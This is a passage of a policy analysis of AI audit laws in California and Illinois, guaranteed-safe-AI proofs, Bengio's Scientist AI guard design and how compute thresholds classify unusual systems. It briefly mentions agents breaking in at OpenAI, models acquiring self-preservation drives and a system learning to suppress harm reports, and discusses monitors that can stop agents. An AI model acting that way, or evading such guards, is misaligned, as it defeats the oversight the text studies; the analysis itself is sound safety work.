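California has tried several times to require audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists earlier bills that lost their audit requirements or never became law. An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they followed their own safety protocols. In a letter the committee quotes, business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked clear standards and sufficient resources. Registering auditors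 and setting criteria for verifiers addresses part of that complaint, and would make it easier to require audits in a later law.

The incidents of 2026 helped the case for outside checks. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, linked the two California laws to OpenAI's disclosure of break-ins by its agents.

### Could a verifier approve another method?

As enacted, SB 813 requires no particular test and lets applicants propose their own methods. An organisation could apply with a plan for examining safety cases, a system's design or how a company contains its agents. If the agency recognised it, the organisation could tell a developer that one of these methods gave good evidence of safety.

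A verifier's opinion that a design was sound might persuade officials, but it would have little legal effect. SB 813 gives the verifier no power to excuse a company from another law. A large developer would still have to address capability thresholds under SB 53, and a provider in Europe would still have to evaluate a model that posed systemic risk.

The earlier draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2026 had two tiers: a minimum standard for obeying state law and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went substantially beyond it. Independent experts could have submitted their own advanced standards for the commission to consider, so an expert could have proposed one for systems with an unusual design, and a verifier could have used it. The enacted law has working groups that advise the agency, but no formal process for outsiders to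 submit a standard.

The July draft would also have had the commission consider whether a verifier could confirm that a system's risk was appropriate for its purpose and the people it might affect. American state laws mostly avoid such judgements of adequacy. The enacted definition requires only expertise in assessing risks and in identifying the metrics and methods used to assess them. Two verifiers could measure the same risk in the same way and disagree about whether it was acceptable, and the law does not resolve that disagreement.

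AB 1405 also gives registered auditors a little leeway, because they must follow widely recognised industry standards suited to the system only where such standards are available. There may be none for an unfamiliar system. The auditor would then have more freedom, but less to support its conclusion if a court or an official questioned it.

### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which described the audit shortly before Governor Pritzker signed the bill, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

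The auditor's report must explain whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, describe any material departures and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements where appropriate. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. The auditor names the people who took part, describes the methods used and discloses any conflicts of interest. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the report, and the developer must publish a summary.

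Suppose a developer promises in its framework to rely on a monitoring system that can stop an agent within ten seconds. The auditor could read the logs and interview engineers to check whether staff kept the monitor running. If the monitor had been off for three weeks, the auditor would report that. The auditor would not have to decide whether ten seconds was fast enough, because the Act leaves that choice to the company.

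An unfamiliar safety method therefore doesn't prevent a developer from passing the audit, as long as the developer describes it precisely enough for someone to check. A vague promise might be easier to keep but harder to audit, and a careful auditor should say so in the report.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In both states, the developer can choose its auditor and pay for the work. An auditor that depends on a few large clients has a reason to avoid upsetting them, even if nobody asks it to change a finding.

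California's safeguards deal mainly with direct conflicts of interest. A verifier can charge market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result. Under AB 1405, an auditor cannot assess its own work or audit a company in which it has a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. It cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Nobody may negotiate for a job with the company while working on its audit.

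Auditors may take a job with the company they audited as soon as the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill, published by CalMatters, would have made them wait 12 months, but the legislature removed this rule. AI laboratories can offer salaries that an audit firm would struggle to match, so the hope of a later job could influence an auditor more than the fee does.

The laws also regulate auditors' reports. In California, an auditor must sign the report, disclose in it any gaps in the evidence or access they had, and keep the supporting records for at least ten years. The disclosure requirement would make it harder to hide limits like those OpenAI placed on its embedded assessors. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. A developer that received a critical report could keep it private and try another auditor the following year.

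In June 2026, two proposals went further. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, under which a federal centre would license verifiers. Anthropic published a framework for regulation that would require each large developer to work with an independent evaluator. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes both.

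| | California | Illinois | Federal draft | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes, every year | Yes, twice a year | Yes, regularly |
| What the outsider checks | Risks, or controls needed to obey state law | Compliance with the Act, and internal controls | Compliance, and the adequacy of the framework | The developer's risk report and safeguards |
| Who sees the findings | The company | State officials; the public sees a summary | The federal centre; the public sees combined findings | The public, apart from confidential details |
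| Main protection against pressure | Conflict-of-interest rules and removal from the register | Disclosure of conflicts, and access for state officials | Licences that the centre can revoke | Freedom to publish criticism, and possible pooled or government funding |

Under the federal draft, private verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework was adequate, a task that Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government should never delegate. The centre could refer problems to the Attorney General for enforcement, so a developer could not just ignore a bad report. But the developer would still hire the verifier, and a verifier with a strict view of adequacy might find few clients.

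Anthropic's suggestion of pooled or government funding addresses payment more directly. If every developer paid into a common fund, an evaluator would not lose income by criticising one of them. Anthropic's proposals deserve some suspicion because it would be among the companies assessed, but this one would reduce the company's own influence. It would work best if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator, which none of the four arrangements clearly provides for.

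Audits done without the company's consent avoid the problem. The committee's examples include the news organisation ProPublica, which investigated a program that predicted whether offenders would commit new crimes, and Twitter users who noticed that the company's image-cropping tool favoured white faces. Neither needed Twitter or the program's maker as a client, and both could work largely from what the systems produced. But an outsider investigating how a laboratory contains unreleased agents needs records and access that only the laboratory or a government with legal powers can provide.

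Developers could also influence audits through the standards that auditors apply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own standards body. If its standards became widely recognised, Californian auditors might have to use them, and developers would then both choose the auditor and help write the criteria. The agency that carries out SB 813 can limit this influence. It must consider standards from governments, auditors and independent experts as well as from AI companies, and its working groups must include AI safety experts alongside engineers from competing firms.

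## Systems claimed to be safe by design

Some researchers want trust in an AI system to rest mainly on its design. Either a proof would show that the system stays within set limits, or engineers would train it to have no goals of its own. Both approaches could reduce some risks, but neither would make testing unnecessary. Someone would still have to check that the proof's assumptions hold in the real world, and a system without goals could still help a person make a weapon.

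### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that tests alone cannot give enough confidence in a highly capable system. OpenAI, for example, spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but a better theory of structures later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

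The proposed approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, including how uncertain that description is;
- a safety specification, which is a mathematical statement of the effects that people will accept; and
- a verifier, which checks whether the system meets the specification in the modelled world and produces a proof or an upper limit on the risk of failure.

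Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of their guarantees. A standard set of tests is at level 2, and automated attempts to make a system fail are at level 4. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the developer can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour is still not covered. At level 10, the proof is short enough for people to read and check. Most evaluations that AI companies now publish would probably rank at level 4 or below.

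### A water tank with an AI controller

Suppose a neural network that nobody fully understands decides each minute how much water to pump into a tank 100 cm deep. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. In the world model, the pump can raise the water by at most 5 cm a minute, and nothing else adds water. Engineers add a simple rule that keeps the pump off for the next minute whenever the level is above 95 cm.

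The proof is short. If the level is 95 cm or lower, a minute of pumping can raise it to 100 cm at most. If the level is above 95 cm, the pump stays off and the water cannot rise. The tank therefore never overflows, whatever the neural network outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues see it as a strength of their approach that it can give a guarantee even if the AI system remains impossible to interpret.

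But the proof assumes that the sensor is accurate. If it reads 2 cm too low, water at 97 cm looks like water at 95 cm, the pump keeps running, and the level can reach 102 cm. The engineers can add this error to the world model and lower the cut-off to 93 cm. The new proof would still fail if the sensor's error grew, the switch stuck or rain got in.

The specification may also leave out something people care about. A controller that never pumps water meets this specification, but the tank's owners would soon have no water.

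Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the risk that the world model is wrong. If the chance of an error is at most *ε* in each step, a system that a verifier has proved safe for *n* steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the tank needs a very accurate model. The last column shows how long the tank would have to run without trouble to support each error rate with 95% confidence. The calculation is the same as the one for a model's 60 failed attempts at a dangerous task.

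| Chance per minute that the model is wrong | Minimum chance of a year without an overflow | Trouble-free running needed |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 59% | 5.7 years |
| One in 100 million | 99.5% | 570 years |
| One in a billion | 99.95% | 5,700 years |

Engineers could run many tanks at once, or test the sensor and the switch separately. Either way, the evidence for the world model comes from observation and testing, which the proof cannot replace.

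A system can also check its assumptions while it runs. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitors that detect when conditions no longer match the world model, and a backup system that maintains a smaller set of safety rules. The tank could have a separate float switch that cuts the power if the water rises while the pump is supposed to be off, and a reviewer would want to see that switch work.

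### From tanks to chatbots

The surroundings of a general-purpose chatbot are much harder to model because they include the people who act on its answers. Critics can reasonably doubt that anyone could describe those people well enough for a proof of safety to provide much assurance.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model would give a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. They also argue that an AI system could carry out a complicated, dangerous plan only if the world were predictable enough to model. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

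The point about explicit assumptions is the most convincing, because a reviewer can challenge an assumption only after finding it. The argument about dangerous plans is weaker. It suggests that an accurate model could exist, but people might not be able to understand or check it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept there may be a trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding when a model includes human behaviour. They suggest listing a range of things a person might do and proving the system safe for all of them. That would be cautious, but a wide enough range would rule out most useful advice, since somebody could misuse almost any of it.

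Broad specifications are also hard to write. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could use an easier measure, such as the number of injuries users report, but a system trained to reduce that number might learn to discourage reports. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this problem but reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what a system should do. They expect better AI to help people write and criticise specifications.

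Ordinary evaluations have a similar weakness. A score on virology questions, for example, is only an indirect measure of the risk of a biological attack. But developers do not usually present such a score as a guarantee, while a company that claims to have proved its system safe encourages people to rely much more heavily on its specification.

The approach looks most practical for narrow claims. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log into without the correct credentials. Even then, the proof has to cover the hardware as well as the software, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

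### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a different design, called Scientist AI, which would predict and explain events without pursuing goals. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who also co-wrote the paper on guaranteed safe AI, founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI.

Today's language models learn by imitating human writing, which is full of people's aims and attempts to persuade. Developers then reward the models for answers that people like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that both steps could give a model goals that nobody chose, including a drive to preserve itself. The Predictor, the central component of Scientist AI, would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

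The design changes the training data to discourage imitation. If a company claims that its product is safe, the data would record that the company made the claim on a certain date. The Predictor would separately assess whether the product is safe by weighing all the evidence. It could learn what people want and why they lie without adopting their goals or copying their lies.

Training would also ignore the effects of the Predictor's answers. If a developer rewarded a system for forecasting bank runs that happened after the forecasts were published, the system could score well by publishing forecasts that caused runs. The Predictor would instead train on a fixed set of past data, so events after it published a forecast would not affect its score in that training run. Developers could add later events to the data for a new version.

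### Guarding another system

Developers could use the Predictor to check the actions of a less trustworthy agent. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) give the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create another weakness. Separate software compares those estimates with limits set by people, then allows the patch, blocks it or refers the decision to a person.

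Bengio and colleagues measure the added risk in log-odds, which for a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The guard calculates how much higher the log-odds of a specified harm would be if the system went ahead than if it did nothing. If a patch would raise the chance of a serious outage from 1% to 3%, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1, so a guard with a limit of 0.5 would block the patch.

Ten patches that each raised the log-odds of an outage by 0.4 would all pass the limit on each action, but if their effects accumulated, the chance of an outage would rise from 1% to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that a real deployment would have to connect the limit on each action to a limit on the total. They leave people to choose which harm to limit and how much extra risk to accept.

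### What the Scientist AI theorem assumes

The paper's main theorem concerns "dangerous" Predictors, meaning those that would push the risk of a chosen harm above a set limit even with the guard in place. It states that

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* describes how common dangerous Predictors are before training. To find it, researchers would group randomly initialised Predictors by how well they fit the training objective and take the highest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is an upper limit on how much training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

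The proof is simple if we grant that *C* and *R* are small, but neither can be calculated directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* should be tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. The Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

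They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The objection is still serious, because one flaw could cause thousands of related mistakes. For instance, a Predictor that misunderstood a common euphemism for self-harm might make the same mistake in every conversation that used it. Bengio and colleagues say that *C* should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, so it would drift towards dangerous Predictors only by accident. That is plausible, but they have not shown it for any specific case.

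The Predictor could also become part of an agent. A developer could ask it which of 20 actions would make the most money, carry out the best one, and repeat. The whole system would then pursue profit, even though the Predictor itself would have no goal. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees do not prevent this. They would put any goal in separate code that people can inspect, and have the guard check each action. A goal written in code is easier to find than one hidden in a neural network, but this protection depends on the developer keeping the guard in place.

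The Predictor might also contain knowledge that does not appear in its output. The design would make it break difficult predictions into statements in ordinary language, and training would penalise reasoning that did not support the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues say these measures solve only part of the problem.

They also exclude deliberate misuse, adversarial questions and mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. The paper sets out requirements for a system that LawZero has not yet built, and it does not give a finished method for labelling the training data. The results so far are therefore mostly theoretical, and regulators have no complete system to compare with an ordinary model.

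### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started funding work on mathematical guarantees in 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple directed. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under such guarantees, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that would verify the system was safe to use.

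Both aims have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled a plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help. ARIA (2025) had set a 1 October application deadline, and he thought it more likely than not that no application would succeed.

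Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

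ARIA has set aside the part of the programme that came closest to a rule for deploying AI and now focuses on software, which is usually easier to describe mathematically than people are. This change does not show that guaranteed safe AI is impossible.

Software also provides some of the best evidence that proofs can help. In an earlier programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, testers made sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Formally verified components, such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood the attacks. The engineers tested these components even though they already had proofs. Ammann notes that proofs have historically become much harder to produce as systems grow, a problem ARIA hopes AI can reduce.

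Ammann also lists getting a regulator to accept a company's safety case as an open problem. The regulator would need good reason to believe that the proof was about the system in question. The company might also want the regulator to check the proof without seeing the company's trade secrets.

### Public money for LawZero

LawZero received its largest public commitment on 16 September 2026, when Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million in funding. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports that Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million. LawZero (2026) plans to spend the money on a larger research team, computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin.

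In LawZero's announcement, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the research project aimed to develop "an inherently safe artificial intelligence". His support does not bind the AI Office, and ARIA's funding does not give a system legal approval in Britain. A developer could cite the Code of Practice's recital on alternative means, but the Code's duty to evaluate, which Bengio helped to draft, would still apply.

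### Evidence for an equal-safety claim

Suppose a developer puts a Predictor in charge of checking an AI agent and claims that the combination is at least as safe as a model that has passed ordinary evaluations. A regulator could reasonably ask for:

- evidence that the safety argument covers the exact version customers will use, including its hardware and settings;
- measurements showing that the argument's assumptions hold where customers will use the system, and a plan for when they do not;
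- an explanation of how the specification covers every harm that the law names, including manipulation in the EU;
- results from the same attacks on both systems, including attempts to fool or remove the guard; and
- the share of harmless requests that each system blocks, since a system that refuses everything would look perfectly safe.

Comparing how the two systems withstand attacks would not be enough to show whether one is safer. Both could withstand a few hundred attacks even if one had a much higher failure rate, because that is too few attacks to measure low failure rates. A sound proof could help by covering cases that testers never tried, but the developer would have to show that the proof's assumptions also held in those cases.

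An outside reviewer would probably still test the finished system, partly because a test can quickly expose a bad argument. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among those that training produces. Finding many would disprove the claim that they are rare, although finding none would not prove it. A reviewer who found a clear failure could ask the developer to fix it without first settling a long theoretical dispute.

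The reviewer would also want to know how a person could misuse the system. A Predictor with no goals might answer questions about dangerous experiments better than most virologists, and someone who stole its parameters could use it without the guard. Testing for dangerous knowledge and protecting the parameters from theft would matter as much for this design as for a chatbot.

Lu and Bengio call Scientist AI complementary to independent verification and controls on the wider system, and they include monitoring in the same plan. A strong design argument might still change how reviewers spend their time. With the water tank, they could test fewer of the neural network's decisions and pay more attention to the sensor and the switch.

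## How an unfamiliar architecture would be classified and disclosed

A developer with a new kind of AI system has to work out which laws apply to the system before it can argue about how to prove the system safe. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all rely heavily on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This measure is easy to apply to a single neural network that a company trains once and then releases, but harder to apply to a system that is made of many models or keeps learning after release.

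### The European tests

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb that a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Language includes computer code, so a system that writes only formal instructions could still meet the test.

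A draft of the guidelines set the figure at 10^22 FLOP and made it a presumption that a company would have to rebut, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The final figure of 10^23 FLOP is only an indication, and the European Commission says it is "not an absolute rule". A program that only plays chess or transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still qualifies if it can do a wide range of tasks, so a design that learns unusually efficiently could be general-purpose despite falling below the figure.

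The stricter duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure as posing systemic risk if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The provider's extra duties then begin when it learns of the decision. To request a reassessment, the provider must wait at least six months and give new reasons.

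A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, training methods and expected use of tools. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. Because the model is compared with the most advanced ones, an argument that fails one year might succeed later as those models improve.

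The European Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties, not as grounds for exemption.

### The American tests

California's SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as an AI model that is trained on a broad range of data, designed to produce general output and adaptable to many kinds of task. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

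The New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same definitions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same three-part test and the same figure, but unlike California's law, it does not define "artificial intelligence model" or mention the computing power that a developer intends to use.

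| Training compute | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 | Probably a general-purpose model, if it generates language, or images or video from text | Not a frontier model |
| More than 10^25 | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| More than 10^26 | Presumed to pose systemic risk | A frontier model, if it also meets the three-part test |

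The states count both integer and floating-point operations, while the AI Act's threshold mentions only the latter. On a literal reading, a developer that trained a network entirely in integer arithmetic could exceed the states' threshold without triggering the AI Act's presumption. The Commission could still designate the model.

Most of SB 53's duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts estimated only a few models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm alert *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, from Crowell & Moring, cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

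### Why laws count compute, and what the count misses

Training compute rises with both a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, so it combines two signs of capability in one number. A company can also estimate it before training starts. One method is to multiply the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 50,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 10 million seconds (about 116 days), would perform 2×10^26 operations. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%.

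The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. None of the four laws' thresholds includes the computing power a released model uses to reason about a question. OpenAI's o1 raised this problem for California's earlier bill.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, can also produce a model that falls below the threshold for presumed systemic risk even though it may have inherited dangerous knowledge. Suppose a company uses 2×10^26 FLOP to train a large model, 2×10^24 to have it write private training data, and 5×10^24 to train a small model on that data. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company must count the compute used to write the data, including any data it throws away, but not the compute used to train the large model. The small model's total is therefore 7×10^24, which is below the threshold.

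Another part of the guidelines could lead to a different result, because the Commission treats everything a provider does with a model after the start of the main training run as development of the same model. It mentions distillation as a technique that makes the boundaries hard to draw. If the small model is only a later stage of the large one, it already legally counts as posing systemic risk. The guidelines do not explain how these two rules fit together. The American laws do not mention distillation, and their wording probably excludes the large model's training, because the small model has its own original training run.

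Better training methods also make a fixed compute threshold less useful. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer four years from now could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using only about 1.3×10^25. The foundation warns that California's law would then miss powerful new models while still covering older, inefficient ones. California's legislature anticipated part of this problem, writing in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

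### System A: forty models and a coordinator

Three hypothetical systems show how these definitions might apply to unusual designs. In each example, the developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue and releases its system in 2027 in the EU and all three states. No court or regulator appears to have decided a similar case.

System A consists of 40 models, each trained separately with 3×10^24 FLOP to specialise in a subject such as law or chemistry. A coordinator, which needed almost no training, sends each request to the right specialists and combines their answers. Each specialist's training used well under 10^25 FLOP, but the total for all 40 is 1.2×10^26, which is above every threshold.

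In Europe, each specialist counts as a general-purpose model if it can do a wide range of tasks, and a chemistry model that writes fluent text probably can. A company that builds its own models into its own product places those models on the market when it sells the product. A's developer could therefore need 40 sets of technical documentation, although one copyright policy could cover all the models.

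The guidelines also require the developer to add up the specialists' training compute if it merges their parameters into a single network. Merging only four would bring the total to 1.2×10^25 FLOP and trigger the presumption of systemic risk.

The Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to "the model's capabilities", but does not say when several models working together become one, so it is unclear how to classify A if the specialists stay separate. The AI Act distinguishes models from the systems that contain them, so A is more naturally interpreted as a system containing 40 models, none of which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk. The answer would probably change if the developer trained the coordinator and specialists further as a single network. Many ordinary language models contain specialised parts and use only a few at a time, and their developers do not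 count each part as a separate model.

The Commission can designate only models, so its power to designate does not fully solve the problem. It would first have to decide that A as a whole is a model, or that a particular specialist is dangerous enough on its own. The AI Office could still monitor A as a system, since the same company made the product and the models inside it.

The argument for counting the sum is stronger under California's SB 53, which defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that works out from its input how to generate outputs. A as a whole fits that description, and it is designed for general use even if some of its specialists are not. On this interpretation, A is a frontier model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations.

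A's developer could reply that the law counts "the original training run", in the singular, and that A had 40 training runs. SB 53 also distinguishes a frontier model from other software used with it, which suggests that combining programs does not always create a new model. A court could accept either side's argument.

New York's wording leads to the same dispute. The developer has a better chance of avoiding the law in Illinois, because the statute there has no definition that equates a model with a system. The same product could therefore be a frontier model in the other two states but not in Illinois.

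Even where the law counts the specialists' combined compute, A's developer could avoid the American threshold by removing seven specialists. The remaining 33 would total 9.9×10^25, and most customers might not notice the difference. A cautious developer would probably still publish a framework and test the whole system, because one specialist's knowledge of chemistry could become more dangerous when another can plan experiments.

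### System B: a model that keeps learning

System B is a single general-purpose model trained with 8×10^25 FLOP. After release, it continues to learn from its work, which adds 5×10^24 FLOP of training each month. After four months the total is exactly 10^26. The American laws cover only models above that figure, so they begin to apply to B at the start of the fifth month.

This date does not matter in Europe, because B was already well above 10^25 FLOP at release. Its developer could calculate that before training and had to notify the Commission then. The later learning does not create a new model, since the Commission treats all of the provider's work after the start of the main training run as part of one model's life. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions.

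B would be awkward to evaluate under these rules. If testers took the 20 business days that the Code of Practice describes as suitable, the live model would receive about 4.6×10^24 FLOP of further training during the tests, more than one of A's specialists receives in total. The developer could freeze a copy for testing, but it would also need a limit on how far the live model could change before the results became out of date, and neither the Act nor the guidelines set one.

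Customers might also run their own copies of B and let them learn separately. Under the guidelines, a customer normally becomes the provider of a modified model once the modification has used more than a third of the original's training compute. For B, a third is about 2.7×10^25, so a customer adding 5×10^24 a month would pass that threshold in the sixth month and take on the duties for systemic risk.

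A customer that does not know B's training compute and cannot estimate it has to use a third of the 10^25 threshold instead. At the same rate of learning, the customer would pass that figure in about 20 days. B's developer should tell its customers how much compute it used to train B, which would spare them months of unnecessary duties.

In California, the later training counts if it is fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or another material modification that the developer applies. B learns automatically, but its developer designed and runs the process, so its learning probably counts. If a system only saved notes and looked them up later, that might not count as training, because saving a note does not change the model's parameters.

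The developer's plans determine when California's duties begin. A frontier developer has started training a frontier model and has used, or "intends to use", enough computing power to cross the threshold. If B's developer always meant to let B learn for more than four months, it probably became a frontier developer when the original training began, and would need a published framework well before release. If it decided to continue only in the third month, it probably became a frontier developer when it made that decision. An outsider would struggle to establish what the company intended.

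It is harder to say when the developer must publish a transparency report. The report is due when a developer deploys a new frontier model, but B is still below the threshold at release, and customers are already using it when it passes 10^26 in the fifth month. The safest course is to publish the report at release. At the latest, the developer should publish it before supplying the version that exceeds the threshold.

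Illinois's law has no clause about intended computing power, so it probably applies to B's developer only from the fifth month. The developer would then need a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency, which can charge $1,000 for each day a statement is missing. Illinois does not require a framework until 2028.

B's developer should also leave a margin for error in its calculations. If the true figure were 30% above an estimate of 8×10^25, it would be 1.04×10^26. The Commission would tolerate that inaccuracy, and B's European status would stay the same anyway. The American statutes contain no such allowance, so the developer might have crossed their threshold at release.

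After the fifth month, the American laws require a new transparency report for each "substantially modified version". The developer decides which changes are substantial and must explain in its framework how it does so. B's developer could promise a new report after every 10^25 operations of further training, which would be every two months, and an earlier one if B crossed a capability threshold. An auditor would have a definite compute figure to check, and the capability test would catch a sudden improvement between reports.

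### System C: a planner behind a proof checker

System C's planner turns a goal written in English into a detailed plan in a formal language. A separate program, the proof checker, releases the plan only if it comes with a valid proof that it obeys a list of safety rules. The planner was trained with 2×10^26 FLOP and can work on almost any subject.

All four laws clearly cover this architecture. The planner's compute is twice the American threshold and 20 times the European one. The checker does not change this, because the American tests depend on the planner's generality and compute, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to treat a powerful model as an ordinary one.

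It is hard to decide whether to test C with the checker on or off. With the checker on, C would score zero on a set of virology questions, because it cannot prove that an answer about a laboratory procedure obeys the rules. That score would not measure how much virology the planner has learned. The planner might outperform most experts with the checker off, but customers could not use it that way.

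The developer needs test results for both the planner alone and the complete system. The first indicate what a thief or a careless employee could do with the planner, and the second what a customer could obtain. Testers should also look for harmful plans that satisfy every rule, and try splitting one harmful plan into several harmless-looking parts.

C's developer would prepare the following documents:

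| Document | What the developer would write | Is "we use another method" enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification | 2.0×10^26 FLOP, and how it made the estimate | No, because the document is about compute |
| EU technical documentation | How it trained and tested the planner, with the results | No, because the results of evaluation must be included |
| Framework for the AI Office, if it signed the Code | Capability tiers for the planner alone, with the checker as a safeguard | No |
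| Model Report, if it signed the Code | Evaluations with the checker on and off, then the argument from the proofs | Only as an addition to evaluation |
| Explanation to the AI Office, if it did not sign | How its measures meet the Act, perhaps with a gap analysis | For some safeguards, but not for the duty to evaluate |
| State frameworks | Its own thresholds, how it checks them, and when it relies on the checker | Mostly, if it covers all ten topics |
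| State transparency reports | Intended uses and restrictions, with a summary of its assessments | Yes, if the framework describes that method |
| State summaries of internal use | Who can run the planner without the checker, and the risks of doing so | Mostly, but proofs do not cover use without the checker |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Records showing that it followed its framework | Yes, if an auditor can verify it |

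### C's filings in Europe

If the practice plans used to train C are not public, C's notification must include the compute used to write them, even those the checker rejected. Suppose the planner wrote 100 plans during training, the checker accepted ten, and the developer trained the planner further on those ten. The compute for all 100 counts, because the planner had to write them all to produce the ten.

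Developers of most general-purpose models, including those without systemic risk, have a separate duty to prepare technical documentation. It must describe the testing process and the evaluation results, so a document containing only proofs would be incomplete. The developer must also give information to companies that build products with C, and should tell them exactly what the checker covers. For instance, if C adds a plain-English summary to each plan, the proof may apply to the plan but not the summary, which could contain dangerous advice.

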